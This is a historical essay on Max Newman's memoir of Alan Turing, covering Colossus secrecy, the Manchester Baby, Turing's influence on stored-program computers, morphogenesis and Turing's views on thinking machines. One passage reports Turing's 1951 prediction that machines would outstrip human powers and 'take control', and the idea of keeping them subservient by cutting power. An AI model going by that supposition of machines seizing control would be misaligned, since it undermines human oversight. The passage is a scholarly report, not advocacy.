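Newman could not have described Colossus in 1955 because it was still secret, although secrecy had not stopped him from passing on some of what he knew. In the summer of 1945 he took Willis Jackson, Manchester's professor of electrical engineering, to Bletchley Park to see what could be salvaged from Colossus, and in December a lorry brought seven to nine tons of parts to the university. Anderson infers that the authorities let Newman pass on general knowledge of electronic computing as long as he left out what it had been used for. But publishing a description was very different from arranging a visit for a colleague, and even in his private letter Newman had asked von Neumann for discretion.

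But Newman could have avoided the misleading clause without mentioning Colossus. A 1946 government press release had named Turing as the originator of the ACE design. Turing called machines like the ACE "practical versions of the universal machine" in a 1947 London lecture. Newman himself told the Royal Society in March 1948 that Turing had introduced the idea of a universal calculating machine independently of Babbage, and the Society printed the lecture. Secrecy therefore explains why Newman left out the war, but not why he wrote that the designers did not know of Turing's work.

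A better defence is that Newman used "their designers" to mean the Americans whose machines existed or were on paper when the war ended. This is the natural reading, and it would exclude Turing. Newman's claim may well be true of Eckert and Mauchly, but if Frankel is right, it is false of von Neumann, who wrote the EDVAC report. Newman had some opportunity to learn this, because he spent three months at Princeton in the autumn of 1946, the year von Neumann set up his computer project there and gave his engineers Turing's 1936 paper to read.

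Turing's ACE report also supports Newman's account, since it cites the EDVAC report and recommends reading the two together. Turing borrowed from the EDVAC report too. His diagram of an adding circuit is essentially von Neumann's, as Copeland and Proudfoot acknowledge, so Anderson goes too far in writing that the ACE report arguably owes nothing to the EDVAC report. The citation shows that Turing had read the EDVAC report by the end of 1945, but not that it prompted his interest in building a machine. Mike Woodger, who joined him at the laboratory in 1946, said that Turing had been drafting designs before he knew he was going there. In surviving pages from a draft of the ACE report, Turing explains why the memory tape in his 1936 paper would not work unchanged in a practical machine, so he was evidently starting from his own paper as well as from von Neumann's.

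Newman may also have believed what he wrote. In a 1975 interview in which he discussed Colossus, he was asked what effect the 1936 paper had had on the scientific world when it appeared. He answered "practically none at all", because engineers did not read that kind of journal, and he thought it "a bit far fetched" to derive Colossus from the paper. Newman was inconsistent on this subject. Anderson quotes him saying that Colossus could not do one thing if an answer was 0 and another if it was 1, while Copeland and Proudfoot quote him saying that it could. But he still doubted the paper's influence after the secrecy ended, which weakens Hodges's claim that secrecy produced the clause. The clause is still misleading, because Newman knew of two people, himself included, who were planning computers in 1945 and had understood the universal machine for nine years.

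### Newman's part at Manchester

Newman doesn't mention his own role, which makes the clause harder to correct from the memoir alone. In 1946 the Royal Society granted him £20,000 for equipment and £3,000 a year for five years to build a computer. He and the physicist Patrick Blackett sat on the committee that appointed F. C. Williams to the Manchester chair of electrical engineering. Williams had just found a way to store a binary digit as a spot of charge on the face of a cathode-ray tube, and needed a computer to use it in.

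Williams told Randell that he knew nothing about computers at the time and that Newman gave "a few lectures" to explain them. In this explanation, each number is kept in a numbered house. The machine brings numbers one at a time to an accumulator, which adds each to the total already there. A stored list of instructions controls these transfers, and a test on the sign of the total can send the machine to a different point in the list. Williams called the first Manchester computer, the Baby, the simplest embodiment of these principles, except that it subtracted instead of adding. It ran its first program on 21 June 1948 and was the first electronic stored-program computer to work. Turing arrived that autumn. Williams thought Turing's major contribution was specifying the punched-tape equipment for input and output.

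Tom Kilburn, who did most of the detailed design, disagreed. In 1997 he told Copeland that Newman had "contributed nothing to the first machine". But in an earlier report, written once the machine was working, he thanked both Newman and Turing for helpful discussion of the mathematical requirements. Anderson also found that in June 1947 Newman gave Kilburn a block diagram of a small computer by Jack Good, a mathematician who had come with Newman from Bletchley. Kilburn had better grounds for discounting the Royal Society grant, because the government's radar establishment paid his salary until October 1948 and the grant's capital was eventually spent on a building.

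The engineers did all the electronic work, but Newman secured the backing and taught them what a computer had to do. Much of what he taught came from American work. Copeland and Proudfoot argue more strongly for Turing's importance than anyone else discussed here, but they find the Baby's logical design virtually identical to one that von Neumann's group had published in 1946. They also show that Kilburn attended Turing's lectures on the ACE in the winter of 1946–47 and at first sketched a machine along Turing's lines, but then abandoned it.

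### Did the 1936 paper shape the stored-program computer?

Historians still disagree about this, partly because a practical stored-program computer requires more than the universal machine in Turing's paper. It also needs a large, fast memory that holds both instructions and numbers, and programs that can alter their own stored instructions. Randell's "full stored-program concept" includes all of this.

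Copeland and Proudfoot regard Turing's 1936 paper as the source. They argue that von Neumann knew from Turing that a universal machine was possible, and saw how to build one when Eckert described the mercury delay line to him. In 1946 von Neumann wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener of Turing's "great positive contribution", and he explained the universal machine in lectures in 1948 and 1949. Julian Bigelow, his chief engineer at Princeton, said that von Neumann understood stored programs better than anyone because he knew Turing's logic. Womersley had also read the paper. In a 1946 summary, he wrote that in 1937–38 he had planned a "Turing machine" made of telephone equipment, but gave up because it would be too slow.

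There is less evidence for the crucial months before the EDVAC report. The writings of von Neumann that Copeland and Proudfoot quote in support date from 1946 or later, so the case for those months depends heavily on Frankel's memory. Eckert and Mauchly claimed that early in 1944, before von Neumann joined them, they had designed a machine that would keep its program in the same kind of memory as its numbers. In the EDVAC report, von Neumann gives a practical reason for the shared memory, and an engineer could reach the same conclusion without having read any logic. The machine needs a great deal of storage for various purposes, and it is "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ".

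Anderson accepts that von Neumann knew Turing's paper, probably by the summer of 1938, but doubts that anyone can measure its effect on him. He finds almost no engineers who had read it. Kilburn said that he had not heard of Turing until perhaps 1947 and that the Turing machine was irrelevant to his work. Anderson thinks Turing influenced the first computers mainly through people who knew him, above all Newman. The evidence supports this better than it supports a direct influence of the paper on the machines, with von Neumann as the important exception. Von Neumann could have learned from Turing why a stored-program machine could do everything, even if the decision to store the program came from the engineers' need for speed.

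Randell now gives Turing somewhat more credit than he did in 1972. At that time he noticed that Turing's ACE report cited the EDVAC report, and he did not study Turing's report closely. Brian Carpenter and Robert Doran's 1977 comparison of the two designs later persuaded him that Turing's provisions for stored programs were fully developed, while those in the EDVAC report were rudimentary. He now thinks he should have included part of Turing's report in his collection of documents on the origins of the computer.

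## What does the memoir say about machine intelligence, and how have biographers used it?

Newman wrote that the designers of the first computers did not know of Turing's logic, but he also held that Turing's work on logic, computers and biology all grew out of one question. He opened his survey of the scientific work by saying that the problem with which Turing started, "and to which he constantly returned", was "the extent and the limitations of mechanistic explanations of nature". In Newman's view, Turing tackled it by proving limited results rather than debating general principles. The 1936 paper established a limit by showing that no machine can decide what is provable. The theory of growth supported mechanistic explanation, since it showed that blind chemical laws could explain at least part of how living things take shape.

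### A single theme

Turing published the theory of growth in 1952 as "The Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis". Morphogenesis is the development of form in living things, and the theory explains how a pattern can appear among cells that start out alike. Diffusion, the drift of a chemical from where there is more of it to where there is less, normally evens out differences. Turing showed that it can increase them when two chemicals react together and spread at different speeds. His first example has two neighbouring cells. In each, chemical X forms at the rate 5X − 6Y + 1 and chemical Y at the rate 6X − 7Y + 1, so nothing changes while both amounts are 1. In an isolated cell, any small departure from this balance dies away. In the example, however, the chemicals can pass between the cells, Y nine times as easily as X. By chance, the first cell might have 1.06 of X and 1.02 of Y, and the second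 0.94 and 0.98. Reactions in the first cell would then add X at a rate of 0.18 and Y at 0.22, while leakage to the second cell would remove X at 0.06 and Y at 0.18. Y normally limits X, but here it leaks away too fast to do so, and the difference between the cells grows. In a ring of many cells the same effect produces evenly spaced peaks, and Turing suggested that such peaks might mark where the tentacles of the freshwater animal Hydra will grow.

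Newman's high opinion of this theory has held up. *The Impact of Alan Turing* describes the 1952 paper as foundational for mathematical biology, where researchers now call such arrangements Turing patterns.

Newman exempts only three papers, all in pure mathematics, from his single theme. He says the rest of Turing's work grew out of technical problems Turing met while pursuing that theme, a description broad enough to cover even the paper on rounding errors. The war work, which Newman could not mention, is harder to fit. The logician Martin Davis explains in a foreword to the 2012 reissue of Sara Turing's *Alan M. Turing* that the Bombe tried possible Enigma settings one after another and rejected those that contradicted what the codebreakers already knew. This did not explain anything in nature, but it does fit the related theme of how much reasoning a machine can take over.

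The word "nature" is also hard to apply to the logic. The decision problem belongs to mathematics, and a proof about it has a bearing on nature only if a mathematician's reasoning is a natural process that a machine might copy. Turing thought it might be. *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* (Jones, 2004) reconstructs, from the BBC's transcripts, a May 1951 talk in which he argued that if real brains are a sort of machine, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Machine intelligence therefore connects the logic and the biology, the two ends of Newman's theme, yet Newman gives it much less space than the ordinal logics.

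Later writers have mostly accepted the theme. Valiunas, in a 2020 essay in *The New Atlantis*, quotes Newman's sentence and thinks he was right to stress it. Stacewicz, Kubiak and Greif (2024), in *Was Turing a (comp) mechanist*, are more cautious. They point out that Turing's model of computation fits some of his fields better than others, that he used other kinds of mechanism, and that he considered whether some things lie beyond mechanism. The growth theory is an example, since its chemicals vary continuously while a Turing machine moves in separate steps. But Newman's sentence covers limitations as well as extent, and there is good evidence that Turing kept thinking about both. Hodges notes that in the same 1951 talk Turing referred to the physicist Arthur Eddington and allowed, in two sentences, that quantum mechanics might make the brain's behaviour uncomputable.

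### Newman on thinking machines

Newman mostly reports conversation about thinking machines. He recalls Turing's funny, well-chosen analogies, especially in arguments about "brains v. machines" in the late 1940s. When people assumed there was an unbridgeable gap between the two, Turing would challenge them to set an exam that a man could pass and a machine could not.

The challenge puts the burden of proof on the sceptic, who has to specify what a machine cannot do. It is also easier for a machine to pass than the test Turing published in 1950, because someone can write a program to answer the questions on a paper once they are fixed. In the 1950 test, the imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The questioner can ask anything and follow up a suspicious answer. The test in Turing's 1951 talk falls somewhere between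 the two, since he compared it to a *viva voce*, or oral examination, with typed questions and answers. Newman's anecdote probably preserves an early spoken form of the idea.

Newman also recalls that Turing proposed, "half seriously", to imitate the unexpected element in human behaviour by putting a roulette wheel in the machine. Proud owners could then say that "My machine", rather than "My little boy", "said such a funny thing this morning". The joke now circulates in a longer version, in which ladies take their computers for walks in the park, but Newman's version comes from someone who had heard Turing talk.

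Newman's phrase "half seriously" understates how seriously Turing took the roulette wheel. Turing returned to it in the 1951 talk, where he suggested that a random process could give a machine the appearance of free will. Engineers included a random-digit generator in the Manchester computer at his request. In the 1950 paper, he thought a random element would be useful in a learning machine, because there may be many satisfactory ways to behave and trying some at random can be quicker than going through them in order.

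Newman declines to summarise Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, so a Fellow who knew Turing only through the memoir would have learned none of the paper's main points. Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game because he thought that answering it from the ordinary use of the words would amount to taking an opinion poll. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. He answered nine objections, including that machines lack consciousness and that Gödel's theorem places limits on them that do not apply to the mind. He ended by proposing to build a simple machine resembling a child's mind and educate it.

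Newman says more about chess, reporting that a program Turing wrote for the game held out for 30 moves. No computer ran the program, so Turing worked out its moves by hand. In its one recorded game, in 1952, it lost to his colleague Alick Glennie. The program examined each of its own moves and each reply, followed captures further, and chose the line that gave the best balance of pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 10. It applied rules about position, such as how freely its pieces could move, only when several moves came out equal.

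Newman doubted that Turing appreciated how far this kind of calculation is from a player's judgement of a position. The criticism was fair for that program, which used position only to break ties. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, chiefly by calculating some 200 million positions a second. Since 2017, programs that learn to judge positions by playing against themselves have done even better.

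### What Newman left out

Turing had been making more ambitious statements since at least February 1947, when he lectured to the London Mathematical Society on the ACE. He told the mathematicians that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*). He was answering the objection from Gödel's theorem and from his own 1936 paper. Those results show that a machine must fail to answer some questions if it never makes a mistake, but not if it can guess and be wrong. Nobody expects a human mathematician to be infallible either. Turing wanted a machine that could learn from experience.

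In 1948 he developed this into a report for the National Physical Laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery". It describes networks of randomly connected simple units, which a teacher could train with signals corresponding to reward and punishment, and compares them to an infant's brain. The report was not published until 1968. Newman may well have known of it through Robin Gandy, who inherited Turing's manuscripts and labelled a typescript of the report (*AMT/C/11* in the Turing Digital Archive). In 1955 Gandy sent Newman a letter with extensive references to Turing's published, unpublished and projected work, which Newman annotated, according to the archive's entry *AMT/A/8*.

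The boldest statements come from the 1951 BBC talk. Turing expected that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to tell a machine's typed answers from a man's. He rejected Ada Lovelace's claim, from her 1840s writing on Babbage's planned computer, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. He said that a machine does only what we order, but we need not know what the consequences will be. He also suggested that people would feel humbled as a species even if they kept thinking machines subservient by switching off the power at the right moments.

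Turing went further in a lecture to the '51 Society, a BBC discussion programme produced in Manchester. He said that once machines could think, they would soon outstrip our feeble powers, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Newman regularly sat on the programme's panel, according to a summary of *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory (c.1951)*.

Newman's bibliography lists the 1950 paper but not the 1947 lecture, the 1948 report or the 1951 talks. These were unpublished, which explains their absence from a list of publications but not their omission from the narrative. The talks were public, and Jones cites a 1949 estimate that a typical broadcast on the same service reached about 90,000 listeners.

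Hodges suspects that Newman was embarrassed, and suggests that he had the Turing test in mind when he wrote of something "gimcrack", meaning flimsy and cheaply made. But Newman uses the word to describe Turing's bicycle, so it isn't evidence of contempt for the test. A milder explanation is that Newman remembered these ideas as talk because he had so often heard them in conversation. Gandy later recalled that Turing wrote the 1950 paper quickly and with enjoyment, and read parts of it aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Newman's memoir conveys this sense of fun, but it doesn't convey Gandy's view that Turing meant the paper as propaganda for taking thinking machines seriously.

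### Newman's own view

Newman had taken part in these discussions. *The Mind and the Computing Machine*, the minutes of an October 1949 philosophy seminar in Manchester, records him asking whether experiments on octopus memory supported the idea that brains store charges as the computer did. He also told the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi that logic could not settle whether minds are machines. He said a machine could follow the rule that produces Gödel's unprovable statements, and the interesting question was whether it could have written Gödel's original paper.

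In a BBC talk a week before Turing's, Newman said that a computer "obeys" instructions only as a train obeys the points on a railway line. But he added that Lovelace's dictum "needs to be received with some reserve", because even a program's author may be unable to predict its course. In January 1952 Newman joined Turing, the brain surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite in a broadcast discussion. Newman objected that a program able to analyse chess completely was no use if it took thousands of millions of years. He also asked whether it would be a long time before a machine stood any chance in the imitation game with no questions barred, and Turing answered at least a hundred years.

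In her chapter *Broadcasts and Intelligent Machinery*, Sara Turing describes Newman's part as "some mild support" for her son, which is about right. Newman accepted that machines might surprise us, and mainly doubted whether they could do in a reasonable time what they could do in principle. He makes a similar point about chess in the memoir. He took thinking machines seriously, and readers could have judged his remark better if he had told them that he and Turing had argued the matter on the radio.

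### The memoir in later biographies

Sara Turing's life of her son appeared in 1959. In her preface she gives special thanks to Newman and his wife, the writer Lyn Irvine, for scrutinising the typescript, and Irvine wrote the foreword. Where the book agrees with the memoir, it is therefore seldom fully independent evidence. The memoir also drew on Sara Turing's help. *AMT/A/7* in the Turing Digital Archive consists of letters to Newman from 1954–5, with recollections of Turing and comments on the memoir from her, Wilkinson, Gandy and Hoskin. Newman's account of the childhood and hers thus both rest largely on her memory.

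Irvine's interpretation is similarly close to Newman's. Newman describes Turing as working everything out from first principles. Irvine calls a similar habit Turing's "ruling principle", and supports this with a letter Turing wrote as a small boy about wanting to make things "from the thing that is commonest in nature". The letter, which Sara Turing supplied, is good independent evidence for a view Newman had already published.

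Elsewhere Sara Turing used her own sources. In *Morphogenesis*, her chapter on the theory of growth, she describes how her son carried a worn British flora on his walks and runs, identified wild flowers, and marked each find on large-scale maps. Newman mentions Turing's game of making things only from materials at hand. In *Last Days and Some Tributes*, Sara Turing adds details, some of them from Gandy, about the improvised laboratory at his house and an experiment in which he gold-plated a spoon, using gold from his grandfather's watch and presumably potassium cyanide. She used this to argue that his death was an accident. Her chapter on the broadcasts also seems to come from her own memory, since she calls his 1951 talk the second in the series when it was the third, and omits the first speaker, the physicist Douglas Hartree.

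Turing's mother, Sara, expected a volume of his collected works to follow soon. Newman was to edit it, but Gandy took over in 1963, and the first volumes came out only in 1992. For many years, biographers who wanted a survey of the science had little except the memoir and her book, which is one reason Newman's emphases lasted.

Hodges's 1983 biography ended biographers' dependence on the memoir. He interviewed surviving witnesses and consulted primary documents, so he could check Newman's account of the life against other testimony. The book ends with an eleven-page author's note that, as Hodges explains in *Update to Alan Turing*, continues from Turing's death and describes how people saw him in the 1960s and 1970s. The historian James Sumner called the note "an impressive historiographic essay" in a 2012 review that Hodges quotes on his website. Hodges's later writing mainly takes from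 the memoir the idea that Turing's thought was unified. It also builds on Newman's regret for the mathematics lost during the war years, asking what Turing might have made of the physics of the brain if he had pursued his 1938 ideas on intuition.

The IEEE Computer Society's 1995 page made the least critical use of the memoir. It copies facts, anecdotes and judgements from it, though it lists the memoir in its bibliography. It repeats the examination challenge almost word for word but stops just before the roulette wheel. The page also draws on independent evidence from Robin Addie's recollections and 1992 interviews with Turing's wartime colleagues Jack Good and Donald Michie, but none of this evidence bears on the passages copied from Newman. As a result, the page refers to Turing's well-known influence on Colossus and, in the next paragraph, repeats Newman's statement that the designers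 of the new computers did not yet know of Turing's work.
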